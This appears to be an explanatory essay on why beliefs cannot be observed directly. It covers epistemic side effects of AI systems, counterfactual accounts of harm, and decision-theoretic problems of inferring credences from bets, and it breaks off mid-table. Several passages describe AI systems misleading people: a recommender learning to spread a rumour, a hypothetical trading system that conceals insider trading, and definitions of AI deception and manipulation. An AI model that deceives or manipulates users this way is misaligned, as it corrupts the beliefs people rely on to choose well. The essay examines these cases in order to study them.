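# Why beliefs cannot be observed directly, and what this means for detecting and repairing harm to them

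## What it means to say that a belief cannot be observed

Someone puts a cake in a shared fridge, meaning to eat it after dinner. A flatmate eats it in the afternoon and tells nobody. For the rest of the day, the owner goes on believing that the cake is in the fridge. That belief is now false, but the only visible change is in the fridge, and the owner looks the same as before.

Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, use a case like this to introduce a problem in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. Researchers in the field had long worried about systems that damage things their instructions never mentioned. The usual example is a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room. Klassen and colleagues pointed out that an action can also change what people or machines know and believe. They argued that damage of this kind may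 be more dangerous than a broken vase and harder to avoid, because beliefs, whether in a head or in a "memory unit", are "largely unobservable". In a talk with the same title, McIlraith says that people can see a physical side effect and respond to it, but nobody can inspect the beliefs in somebody else's head.

The claim sounds obvious. How much trouble it causes depends on what "unobservable" means, and on what a belief is.

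### Agents, beliefs and knowledge

An agent is anything that acts on what it takes to be true, such as a person, a robot or a program that trades shares. A belief is the state of taking something to be true, whether or not it is. Philosophers use the word more broadly than people ordinarily do. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) include the belief that one has a head. The word implies neither faith nor doubt, and an agent can believe something without thinking about it at the time. Someone who has a cake still believes they have it while talking on the phone about something else.

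Ma and Valton (2023) apply the same definition to machines in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*. They draw on the computer scientist Don Perlis, who defines a belief as a piece of data, true or false, that an agent can use in its reasoning. They suggest that anyone who doubts that a program can have beliefs may speak of "belief-like states" instead and lose little by doing so.

Beliefs also vary in strength. A credence is that strength written as a number, from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). An owner who knows the flatmate's habits might have a credence of 0.8 that the cake has survived. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) report in *Belief* that it is still disputed whether plain belief is just a high credence or a separate kind of state.

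Klassen and colleagues define knowledge as true belief, leaving out further conditions that philosophers add, such as good justification. At noon the owner knew that there was cake in the fridge. By four o'clock the flatmate had made that belief false, and so had destroyed the owner's knowledge without changing the belief. Perfect brain scans at noon and at four would have shown no change in it. Detecting the damage requires knowing both what the person believes and what the facts are.

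The unobservability of belief is easy to confuse with partial observability, a setting in which an agent sees only some of the facts that matter to its choices. Klassen and colleagues built a simulated kitchen in which the human cannot see into closed cupboards or watch what the robot does, while the robot can see the whole kitchen. Because the cupboards are closed, the human can be wrong about where the dishes are. Partial observability here limits the human's view of the world, whereas the unobservability of belief limits everyone else's view of the human. Even the robot, which can see inside the cupboards, cannot see what the human believes is in them. The researchers had to write the human's possible ways of behaving into the simulation by hand.

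### Unseen, badly measured, or left open by the evidence

People who call beliefs unobservable may mean that we can only infer another person's beliefs, not perceive them. The psychologist Alan Leslie took this view of mental states in general in 1987, holding that the senses give no access to them. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher disagrees, and thinks we can sometimes tell by perception alone that another person is angry. *The myth of the hidden* (2009), a dissertation at University College London, also defends the idea that people sometimes perceive each other's mental states. Anger is a favourable case for that side because it comes with a flushed face and clenched fists, whereas a belief about the contents of a fridge has no characteristic expression.

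For detecting beliefs, it matters little who is right. Overgaard (2017), in *The Unobservability Thesis*, gives examples of things that nobody strictly sees but anyone can identify by looking. People identify wind by seeing leaves whirl and branches shake. Light may be another example. The physicist Arthur Zajonc devised a box into which a lamp shines without lighting up the walls or anything inside. A viewer who looks in sees darkness until someone moves an object into the beam, and then sees the object brightly lit. If Overgaard is right about this, light itself is invisible, yet people can easily tell whether the lights are on.

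A separate complaint is that the available measurements are noisy. Psychologists ask people what they believe, or they use indirect tests such as the Implicit Association Test, which draws on automatic responses like reaction times. People answer in a hurry, guess, misremember and shade the truth. More measurements help when these errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel out, but not when everyone shades the truth in the same direction.

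Temperature, like belief, cannot be observed directly. A person reading a thermometer sees a column of liquid and infers the temperature. This inference is very reliable, partly because there is a definite physical quantity to measure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that whoever knows the average kinetic energy of the molecules knows all there is to know about the temperature. The liquid also expands with heat in a regular way that depends on little else, and anyone can check one thermometer against another.

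A person's behaviour depends on their other beliefs and their desires as well as on any single belief. Someone who expects rain will take an umbrella only if they also think umbrellas keep rain off and would rather stay dry. So someone who leaves with an umbrella may be nearly sure of rain, or may hate getting wet so much that what they see as a 10% chance of rain is enough. Someone who leaves without one may expect sunshine or may like the rain. Even an accurate recording of a thousand departures would not settle which explanation is right, because both predict the same behaviour.

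This is a problem of identifiability. A belief is identifiable when no other belief would have produced the same evidence. Even a complete record of someone's bets can fail to identify a belief. If a belief is unidentifiable, more evidence of the same kind will not help identify it. A new kind of evidence might, such as the person's answer when asked how they feel about getting wet, and so might an assumption that the observer is willing to make without proof.

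### What there would be to observe

Whether some further kind of evidence could always settle what a person believes depends on what beliefs are, and philosophers disagree about that. For example, they disagree about whether a complete record of everything a person ever did and said would leave out any facts about that person's beliefs.

Representationalists think a belief is something stored in the mind, roughly as a sentence or a map, which the mind calls up when it is relevant. Eric Schwitzgebel rejects this account but concedes in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) that it is probably the dominant one. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, illustrates the idea by comparing whether a person believes there is milk in the fridge to whether that person has a virus. Outsiders can often make a good guess from the symptoms, but the fact itself is internal, and a sufficiently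 advanced physiology could establish it even for someone determined to keep quiet or lie. On this view, better instruments could eventually make beliefs observable.

Even so, looking inside would not be simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary robot that stores a sentence in machine code meaning that water is H2O. This counts as a belief only if the robot also uses the sentence to draw conclusions and answer questions. An investigator who found the sentence would have to work out what it meant and what the rest of the machine did with it. Some beliefs correspond to no stored item at all. Mandelbaum and Ballarini give the example of whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States. Hardly anyone has ever considered this, yet people would deny it at once because the answer follows easily from things they have stored. Mandelbaum and Ballarini also describe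 models of memory in which one person holds several copies of a belief in separate compartments, so an investigator who found one copy changed could not assume that the others had changed too.

Dispositionalists care less about what is inside the believer. They hold that to believe something is to tend to act and react as if it were true, for example by agreeing when asked, relying on it when making plans, and showing surprise if it turns out to be false. One of their examples is an imagined alien, Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever kind of brain he has, if any.

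A record of actual behaviour would still be incomplete for a dispositionalist, because a tendency covers what a person would do in circumstances that never arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three examples of people whose beliefs may never show: a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet, a person who has recently become paralysed, and an American homebody who believes that Nice has at least one church. Traditional dispositionalists could reply that the record only needs to include what these people would have done if things had been different. More recent ones, including Schwitzgebel, also count private reactions, such as the Muscovite's silent disapproval. That fits his case better, but it means nobody else can observe part of the belief. Schwitzgebel also claims that the account can handle people who only half believe something. Moore and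 Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel's revisions do not succeed.

For Dennett, a believer is any system whose behaviour an observer can predict reliably and in detail by treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe and want in its situation, and from that predicts what it will do. Dennett imagines overhearing a Mrs Gardner on the telephone, talking to someone who is coming home within the hour with the boss and will pick up some wine. The listener predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian who knew only physics would have to calculate every turn and near-collision on the way to reach the same prediction. On Dennett's view, a system believes whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes to it, so there is no fact about its beliefs beyond the full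 pattern of its behaviour. Where two interpretations predict equally well, as they may for people who seem to contradict or deceive themselves, there is no further fact about which is correct. Dennett thought that ties between radically different interpretations hardly matter in practice for human beings.

Donald Davidson reached a similar position by thinking about language. An interpreter of an unknown language needs to know what a speaker believes to work out what the words mean, but also needs to know what the words mean to work out what the speaker believes. Davidson's solution is to assume that the speaker is mostly right about plain things nearby, such as a rabbit running past, and then to adjust the guesses about meaning and belief together until they fit. More than one finished interpretation will fit everything the speaker does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's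 *Donald Davidson*, he regarded this as more than a limit on what interpreters can find out. His teacher W. V. O. Quine had said much the same about meaning, that the fact interpreters are looking for does not exist.

Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. The comparison is only partly reassuring. The two scales don't disagree, because a simple rule converts 20 °C to 68 °F. No such rule reconciles an interpretation in which the owner expects cake with one in which the owner does not, so anyone who wants to know whether the flatmate misled the owner gets two answers.

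These disputes are about how much a perfect instrument could reveal. They matter less to someone who has to judge a belief today, because on all three accounts the short stretch of behaviour that anyone can observe may not be enough to determine what a person believes.

They are also separate from the older problem of other minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* describes that problem as how anyone can know that other beings have thoughts and feelings at all. Philosophers have answered by analogy with their own case, by arguing that minds best explain what others do, and more recently by appealing to what others say. A person could accept any of these answers and still not know whether the flatmate's victim expects cake tonight. Conversely, someone who denies that a delivery robot has a mind still needs to know which address it has on file.

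### Why only "largely"

Many of a person's beliefs are easy to establish. Dennett writes that in familiar cases, attributing a belief looks as reliable as "counting beans in a dish". His working rule is to assume that people believe the truths that matter to them and that their experience has made available to them. For example, people will not believe someone who watched a gun being loaded and later claims not to have known it was loaded. Dennett doubts that anyone could ever count beliefs, but he supposes that if someone could, this rule would cover more than nine-tenths of a person's beliefs. If "largely" referred to the number of beliefs, the claim of Klassen and colleagues would therefore look wrong.

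Several kinds of belief fall outside the rule. Some people hide what they think, like the Muscovite, and some beliefs never have an occasion to show. Klassen and colleagues add that people fail to draw inferences, hold conflicting beliefs and forget things. Dennett tells of a man in a bar who telephoned a biologist to settle a bet by asking whether rabbits are birds, and swore when the answer was no. It would take a long story to make it credible that he really believed they were.

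Exact credences are also hard to measure because asking for one may produce an answer more precise than the belief itself. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. Putting a thought into words often forces people to be more precise than they were before they spoke, and asking for a credence to two decimal places may do the same.

False beliefs matter most to anyone worried about harm. As Dennett admits, a rule that credits people with the truths around them will miss these beliefs. To attribute a false belief, an observer needs to know how the person came by it, and that history usually consists of true beliefs. The cake is an easy case because the history is known. The owner put it in the fridge, has not opened the door since, and has heard nothing from the flatmate. Anyone who knows those three facts can be nearly certain what the owner believes without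 observing the belief directly. An observer who came into the kitchen at four o'clock and saw only an empty shelf and a person on the phone would have no basis for attributing that belief.

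## How an action can harm what someone believes

When the flatmate ate the cake, the owner also lost some knowledge. Klassen and colleagues call this an epistemic effect, meaning any change an action makes to what an agent knows or believes. Most epistemic effects are harmless. For example, someone who sees a friend pick up the car keys concludes that the friend is going out, and usually nobody minds.

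An epistemic side effect is an epistemic effect that is not part of the acting system's stated objective. Machines can easily produce these. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, which designers usually calculate from the state of the environment alone. Such a reward doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, so any effect the system has on them is a side effect.

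A side effect in this sense need not be an accident. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (2022), an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, refers to "unintended changes" to knowledge or beliefs, but its definition, like the later one, depends only on what the objective leaves out. For example, suppose a recommender system earns reward when people keep watching. If people who believe a certain rumour watch more, the system may learn to spread the rumour. The resulting belief is a side effect because the objective doesn't mention it, even though the system earns reward by spreading it.

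An epistemic harm is an epistemic effect that leaves an agent worse off, either in its beliefs or in what it does because of them. Some epistemic harms are the objective of an action rather than a side effect, as when someone instructs a program to spread a false story about a bank.

### Harm without deception

Lying, deception and manipulation usually involve an aim, but an epistemic harm need not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This doesn't require a lie, or even a statement. In an example from Kant, a person packs a bag as though going on holiday in order to catch a thief. Many philosophers think the intention matters. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning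 the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers say Steffi has deceived Paul, though many others would say she has only misled him.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a test of intention, due to Ward and colleagues, that does not require looking into anyone's mind. Under this test, an agent intended an outcome if they would have chosen differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. The person with the bag would not have packed if the thief had already been certain to think the house was empty, so that person intended the false belief. The flatmate was hungry and would have eaten the cake even if the owner had been certain to form a false belief about it anyway, so the flatmate caused a false belief without deceiving anyone.

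Machines can also mislead people without aiming to. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it states that it will trade and will not tell the user. Nothing in the system selects silence for its effect on the user's beliefs, even though the output looks deceitful. More realistically, a language model may repeat a popular misconception simply because its training made the false sentence likely. A user who acts on the misconception is no better off because the model had no intent to deceive.

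Some researchers define deception without reference to intention. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines it as a signal that systematically induces false beliefs that change what the receiver does in the sender's favour. That definition covers more machines, but the sender still has to gain something. In a simulation by Klassen and colleagues, a robot crossing a kitchen knocks over a "Wet Floor" sign, but it gains nothing if someone then believes the floor is dry. Manipulation is also a narrower idea than epistemic harm. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An epistemic harm can occur without the first three.

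### False beliefs, ignorance and unwelcome truths

Klassen and colleagues sort epistemic side effects by whether the affected agent ends up with a false belief, ignorance or a true belief.

A system can create a false belief by saying something untrue or by acting in a way that others misread. For example, someone might see a friend pick up the car keys and expect them to drive off, when the friend is only tidying the table. A system can also make a true belief false by secretly changing the thing the belief is about.

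The cake is an example of a covert change. Watching for changes in people's beliefs would miss it, because the owner's belief did not change. Preventing changes in belief would not help either. Klassen and colleagues mention earlier work in which a machine earns reward for keeping a human's belief stable, and they point out that stability may be undesirable when the world is changing. An unchanged belief can also become true again. If the flatmate put an identical cake in the fridge at six o'clock, the owner would once again know that there was cake, although philosophers who require more of knowledge than true belief might call that luck rather than knowledge.

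The examples of ignorance are a robot that moves objects to unknown locations and a person who changes somebody else's password. A robot can also make itself ignorant, for example if it clears a table by throwing things over its shoulder and loses track of where they are. In the password example, the account holder probably still believes the old password works until they next try to log in. The failed login removes that false belief and leaves them ignorant of the new password. This is better in one respect, because people who know that they don't know something can go and find out. But ignorance can also go unnoticed. Klassen and colleagues worry about a driver who hits a cyclist because the driver doesn't know the cyclist is there.

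True beliefs can also do harm. In one example, Bob falsely believes that the mall is closed and that it would be safe to visit if it were open. In fact it is open, and there is a pandemic. Bob's virtual assistant tells him that the mall is open, so he may go and get infected. His false belief that the mall was closed had been protecting him from his false belief that it was safe. Telling someone about their own surprise party does a different kind of harm. The resulting belief is true and doesn't lead to a bad choice, but it spoils a surprise that other people had worked to keep secret.

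Brandon Carey's *Misinformation and Epistemic Harm* (2023) goes further and counts some true information as misinformation. Carey's criterion is whether the information tends to lower the overall quality of a person's epistemic position, roughly how well placed they are to know things. That would not obviously cover Bob, whose health suffered but who is better informed than before.

### Worse off than what?

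Klassen and colleagues allow that an epistemic side effect can be bad in itself, as a false belief might be, or bad because of the choices it leads to. An action can therefore help someone by one standard and harm them by the other. The assistant removed one of Bob's false beliefs, which did him some good if false beliefs are bad in themselves, but it did him harm when judged by his choices.

Both standards also need a baseline. Comparing the result with how things stood before the action can miss harm. Suppose an assistant filters out a warning about a gas leak. Its user knows no less than they did yesterday, but the assistant has plainly made them worse off than they would have been if the warning had reached them.

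That last phrase is the core of what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm. On this account, an action harms a person if and only if the person would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this idea into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*. They begin with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so 80% also survive. Doctors nevertheless prefer treatment 1 because everyone who dies after receiving it would have died anyway, whereas half of the people treatment 2 kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered on their own.

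Leaving out background conditions, the harm done by an action *a* that led to outcome *y* is

*h*(*a*, *y*) = Σ P(*y*\* | *a*, *y*) × max{0, U(*y*\*) − U(*y*)}

Here *y*\* is an outcome that might have occurred under some default action, such as giving no treatment, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. For each such outcome, the formula takes how much better off the person would have been, or zero if they would have been no better off, and weights it by the probability of that outcome given what actually happened. A matching formula measures benefit. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the overall gain over the default. For example, out of every 100 patients, treatment 1 saves 30 who would have died untreated and kills nobody. Treatment 2 saves 40 who would have died untreated and kills 20, but 10 of those 20 would have died anyway, so only the other 10 count as harmed.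 Under either treatment, 30 more patients survive than would have survived untreated.

A clinical trial cannot distinguish the treatments in this way, because no patient both takes a treatment and goes without it. Richens and colleagues note that the two outcomes "cannot be jointly measured". The survival figures still give an upper limit on harm, because the share of patients harmed cannot exceed either the share who die when treated or the share who would survive untreated. In this example the limit is 20% for both treatments, although the true figures are 0% and 10%.

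This definition is harder to apply to beliefs. Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that the last train leaves at eleven, when it leaves at ten. To establish harm to the traveller's beliefs, an observer needs to know what the traveller now believes and what they would have believed otherwise. The observer can at least see whether the patient in the medical case is alive, but has to infer what the traveller now believes. Nobody can observe what the traveller would have believed otherwise, even with a perfect brain scanner, because the traveller never held that belief. Randomised trials can estimate the average difference between people who used a chatbot and people who did not, but they cannot show what this traveller would have believed.

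The comparison also has to include the facts. In the cake case the two beliefs are identical, so an observer who compared only the beliefs would find no harm.

In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), the LSE philosopher Adam Wingårdh argues that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off otherwise. Without the chatbot, the traveller might have checked the timetable, asked a stranger or guessed, and there may be no fact about which. Richens and colleagues use probabilities here, which in their models express uncertainty about hidden conditions that determine what would have happened. If Wingårdh is right, there may often be no such fact to be uncertain about.

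### Choosing the baseline

Even if there is always a fact about what would have happened, somebody has to choose which alternative to compare the action with. Richens and colleagues discuss Alice, who decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. Bob would have been happier with the clubs, but it seems wrong to say that Alice harmed him. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, it seems right to say that she did. Richens and colleagues think the causes are the same in both cases and only the default action used for comparison differs. They leave the choice of default to whoever asks the question.

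Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. For them, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is below the default and worse than an outcome some alternative would have caused. In their example, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip. They accept that reasonable people can disagree about the default, and they regard this flexibility as a strength.

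The same issue arises when an assistant notices a user's mistake and says nothing. If assistants are expected to answer only what people ask, the assistant has merely failed to help, but if the user is paying for financial advice and the mistake concerns their pension, its silence looks like harm.

Beckers and colleagues also discuss a case where the simple comparison fails. Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, but it surely harmed him. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, then ask what would have happened without the heart attack. He would have lived, so the heart attack counts as a cause of his death. Richens and colleagues reach a similar result by measuring harm along one causal path at a time. False beliefs often arise in the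 same way. If the chatbot gave the traveller a wrong departure time that they were about to read on an old poster anyway, it still misled them.

The two groups disagree about harm that someone else later repairs. Richens and colleagues describe a thief who takes money from Bob and a colleague who pities Bob and repays him. They argue that a definition that depends on falling below a default level has trouble counting the theft as harm, because Bob ends up where he started. It likewise seems odd to say that the chatbot did nothing wrong if a passer-by tells the traveller the correct time a minute later. Measuring the chatbot's contribution separately seems more useful for deciding who is responsible for a false belief, while whether the traveller needs help depends only on the state they end up in.

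The tooth fairy, an example from Klassen and colleagues, tests all of these ideas. Parents tell a child that a fairy leaves money in exchange for teeth. This is deception on the traditional definition, since the parents know the story is false and want the child to believe it. If false beliefs are bad in themselves, it is a small harm. If harm is judged by the child's choices, it is hardly a harm, because usually the worst result is that the child puts a tooth under a pillow. The counterfactual formula gives no answer until someone decides how much weight to give truth against delight. Beckers and colleagues do not insist on using the affected person's own preferences. They suggest that a parent's view of what is good for a child might count in deciding whether withholding ice cream does harm, and the same could apply to the tooth fairy. The child might also have heard about the fairy at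 school the next day, which makes this another cannonball case.

If the child asks a virtual assistant whether the fairy is real, a truthful answer would remove a false belief, but many parents would be furious. So a system that only minimised false beliefs would sometimes do what people regard as harm. This can also happen with adults. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) cites the suggestion that a physiotherapy robot might help stroke patients by obscuring how far they have progressed. That is more troubling, because an adult patient may have to make decisions that depend on the truth.

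### Is hidden harm worse?

Klassen and colleagues' claim that epistemic side effects may be more dangerous than physical ones takes up a single sentence of their paper. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system can change what people and machines believe without anyone having asked it to.
2. Agents act on their beliefs, so a bad change can lead to serious damage.
3. Beliefs are largely unobservable.
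4. Damage that nobody can observe is harder to avoid, and harder to repair, than damage that people can see.
5. Therefore epistemic side effects may be more dangerous than physical ones.

The examples already given support premises 1 and 2. Klassen and colleagues add that a false belief in a military setting could lead someone to choose a catastrophic action. Premise 3 holds far more for some beliefs than for others. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows from premise 4 only if physical side effects are mostly visible.

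Many physical side effects are also hard to observe. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) classifies side effects by several properties, including whether the acting system can observe them fully, partly or not at all, and separately by whether anyone can reverse them. A repair robot might fit a pipe that slowly releases lead into a family's drinking water. The water looks clean for years, and by the time anyone finds out, some of the damage is permanent. A false belief about cake is just as hard to see, but a sentence can correct it. Comparing a hidden belief with a broken vase therefore exaggerates the difference between harm to beliefs and physical harm. Lead poisoning is a fairer comparison. It is still easier to detect than a false belief, because a doctor who suspects it can order a blood test, which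 does not depend on what the patient wants or is willing to say.

For beliefs, the nearest equivalent is asking a question. "Is there any cake left?" would reveal the owner's mistake at once, since the owner has no reason to lie. Many false beliefs can be found this way, and they are among the easiest harms to repair. But somebody has to think of the question. The flatmate could, and so could a robot that keeps a record of what it has moved, but a stranger wouldn't know which of the owner's beliefs to ask about. Some questions also cause the harm they are meant to detect, such as asking a friend whether they know about their surprise party.

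A more basic objection is that avoiding harm requires prediction, not observation. A robot can steer around a vase without seeing it break. It can also put the dishes back where a person expects them without observing that expectation, which is roughly how the method that Klassen and colleagues tested in their simulated kitchen works. They also suggest that a system able to attribute mental states to others might be able to use reasoning to avoid epistemic harms. Observation would also not be enough on its own. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a robot may see the scratch it has left on a wall without knowing that anyone minds. A system that could observe Bob's beliefs perfectly would see him learn something true about the mall, but would still need to predict where he would go next.

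Still, a system that harms people without finding out will not learn to predict such harm better. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe systems that learn about their side effects from users' feedback, which can be biased or late. When the harm is a false belief, the feedback may never come. People who slip on a wet floor can complain about the fall, and people with lead poisoning may eventually feel ill enough to see a doctor, but a false belief seems true to the people who hold it. They have nothing to report until it causes them visible trouble, and even then they may blame something else. The argument is therefore strongest for false beliefs that their holders have no occasion to test, caused by systems that keep no record of what they did. It is weak for beliefs like the owner's, which will be corrected as soon as somebody opens the fridge.

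## Why choices do not reveal beliefs

Someone who takes an umbrella may be nearly sure of rain or may just hate getting wet. Three founders of modern decision theory, the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, thought that bets could separate these explanations, because the observer chooses the prizes. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, adds that people bet to profit from the way they think the world will go, not to change it. Bets should also show which beliefs people are prepared to act on.

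### From bets to credences

De Finetti's version is the simplest. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If someone will pay up to $3 for it, their credence in rain is 0.3, because 0.3 × $10 = $3. This works only if every dollar is worth the same to them. A cautious person with a credence of 0.3 might refuse to pay more than $2.

Ramsey therefore measured how much people value things before measuring their credences. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* sets out the steps. The observer first looks for an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth doesn't matter to the person in itself, as might be the case for a coin in another room having landed heads. The observer then offers either a bicycle for heads and a radio for tails, or the reverse. A person who prefers the bicycle but doesn't mind which offer they get must think heads and tails equally likely.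 The observer can now use the coin to measure how much the person values other things, then work out their other credences from those values.

Savage's theorem of 1954 covers both steps at once. Savage listed conditions that a consistent set of choices should meet, and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if maximising expected utility. For each option *f*, that is the sum

Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*))

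Here *s* is a state (one way things could turn out), *p*(*s*) is the person's credence in it, *f*(*s*) is the prize the option pays in that state, and *u* measures how good a prize is for the person. The theorem recovers exactly one set of credences from a person's choices only if a given prize is worth the same to them in every state.

### The identification problem

Often it is not. Economists speak of state-dependent utility when the value of a prize to someone depends on which outcome comes about. The formula then needs a separate utility function *u*ₛ for each state:

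Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*ₛ(*f*(*s*))

Now replace the person's credences with any others, *q*(*s*), that rule out none of the same states. This multiplies the credence in each state by *q*(*s*)/*p*(*s*). Dividing the utility in that state by the same factor cancels the change:

*q*(*s*) × [*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)] × *u*ₛ(*f*(*s*)) = *p*(*s*) × *u*ₛ(*f*(*s*))

Every option keeps the same total, so the person makes the same choices. Since *q* could be almost anything, infinitely many sets of credences fit these choices, even if an observer has seen the person choose from every possible menu of bets on these states.

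Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, illustrates the problem with a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome and may recover within a year. Extra money would be worth more to her if he were well enough to enjoy it with her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her credence in his recovery is 0.2 and that a dollar is worth four times as much to her if he recovers. A dollar paid if he recovers then has a weight of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and a dollar paid if he stays paralysed has a weight of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. She will therefore accept any bet on his recovery at better than even odds, as will a stranger who has a credence of 0.5 and no stake in whether he recovers.

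Many other people would bet in the same way:

| Credence that he recovers | Value of a dollar if he recovers, relative to its value if he does not |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 times as much |
| 0.2 | 4 times as much |
| 0.5 | the same |
| 0.9 | one-ninth as much |

The person in the last row might be a wife who is confident that her husband will recover but knows she would badly need money for nursing care if he didn't.

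Ramsey's coin does not solve this problem. The wife doesn't mind whether she gets $100 on recovery and $20 on paralysis or the reverse, so recovery passes the test of swapping prizes for an ethically neutral event with a credence of 0.5, even though it is obviously not neutral for her. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, argues that insisting on a truly neutral event assumes the problem away, because choices alone cannot establish that an event is neutral.

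Some kinds of state-dependent utility violate Savage's conditions. In one of Baccelli's examples, Mr Smith thinks his wife has a 50% chance of surviving an operation. If she dies, he will become more cautious, and his utility for a sum of money will fall from the dollar amount to its square root. He is offered a choice between two bets with the same prize. The first pays if the operation fails. The second pays if it succeeds and a one-in-five draw also comes up, which he thinks has a 10% chance of happening. With a prize of $100, he prefers the second bet, since 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. With a prize of $9, he prefers the first, since 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.1 × 9. An observer can see that something is wrong, because the event he seems to think more likely changes with the size of the prize.

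The paralysed man's wife always prefers more money to less, and she accepts the same odds whether the stake is $9 or $100. Her choices meet all of Savage's conditions, but the credence his method assigns to her is still wrong.

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty with Savage in letters, including one of 8 January 1971 (published in 1987). Tsakas reports that Savage admitted "the problem is serious" but was willing to live with it until something better came along.

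### When the wrong credence matters

For some purposes, Savage did not need to know a person's actual credence. An insurer who wants to predict which other policies the wife would buy against her husband's continued paralysis can treat her as if she were the stranger with a credence of 0.5, because all the rows in the table give the same predictions about bets of that kind. Tsakas contrasts this with predicting whether she will book a holiday for next summer, where her actual credence matters.

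The difference also matters to anyone who wants to correct mistaken beliefs. Suppose a doctor whom both women trust completely tells them that the chance of recovery is 20%. The wife already thought so, and goes on accepting even odds. The stranger stops accepting them and asks for four to one. Only the stranger held a mistaken belief before the doctor spoke, even though both women were making the same bets.

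Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives the example of an insurer who attributes the wrong credences to a client. The insurer may predict all of the client's present choices correctly and still misjudge how the client will respond to new information. The insurer may then offer a revised policy that the client would gladly accept but that removes the client's reason to take the precautions the insurer is counting on.

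### Assumptions, influence and hypothetical choices

The usual reply is to assume that utility does not depend on the state. This is reasonable when people bet on something that makes no difference to them, such as the weather in a distant city. For the wife, the assumption gives the wrong answer, and none of her choices between bets on recovery could reveal the error. Karni calls the assumption a convention because nothing in the choices supports it. Paying people for accurate forecasts also relies on it, because choosing a forecast amounts to choosing a bet.

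The economist Jacques Drèze proposed looking at people who can influence the outcome. Suppose the wife can raise her husband's chance of recovery from 0.2 to 0.4 by helping with his exercises. An observer who mistakes her original credence in recovery of 0.2 for 0.5 has multiplied it by 2.5 and her credence in paralysis by 0.625. The same factors turn her new credences of 0.4 and 0.6 into 1 and 0.375, which add up to 1.375. But credences in the only two possible outcomes must add up to 1, so the mistaken account that fit her choices when she could only bet fails once she can also help.

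Baccelli proves more generally that the credences become unique if the person can shift the probabilities in at least as many independent ways as there are outcomes. The proof assumes that influencing the outcome is no burden to the person, or is equally burdensome however they do it. A wife who finds the exercises exhausting would not meet this condition. The proof also assumes that the value of a prize in a given state does not depend on which bet it came from. Tsakas adds that the method works only for outcomes that are still open. It could not reveal whether someone believes that there is cake in the fridge now, because nobody can influence a fact that is already settled.

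An observer could also ask the wife a hypothetical question about which bets she would take if she knew that her husband's chance of recovery was 50%. If she said that she would then give up $4 in the case of paralysis for $1 in the case of recovery, the observer could correct her real bets by that factor of four. But she cannot make that choice in reality, so the observer has to take her word for it. In the earlier of his two papers, Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond actual choices in some way like this.

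### Identification by proxy

Tsakas's own solution uses real bets, but on what he calls a proxy, which is something other than the outcome the person cares about. In his main example, the proxy is whether the husband receives a new drug or a placebo in a clinical trial.

To continue with invented numbers, suppose the wife knows that her husband has a 50% chance of receiving the drug. Her credence in his recovery is 0.6 if he gets the drug and 0.2 if he gets the placebo, which is also what it was before anyone mentioned a trial. Her credences in the four possible combinations are then as follows:

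| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.30 | 0.20 |
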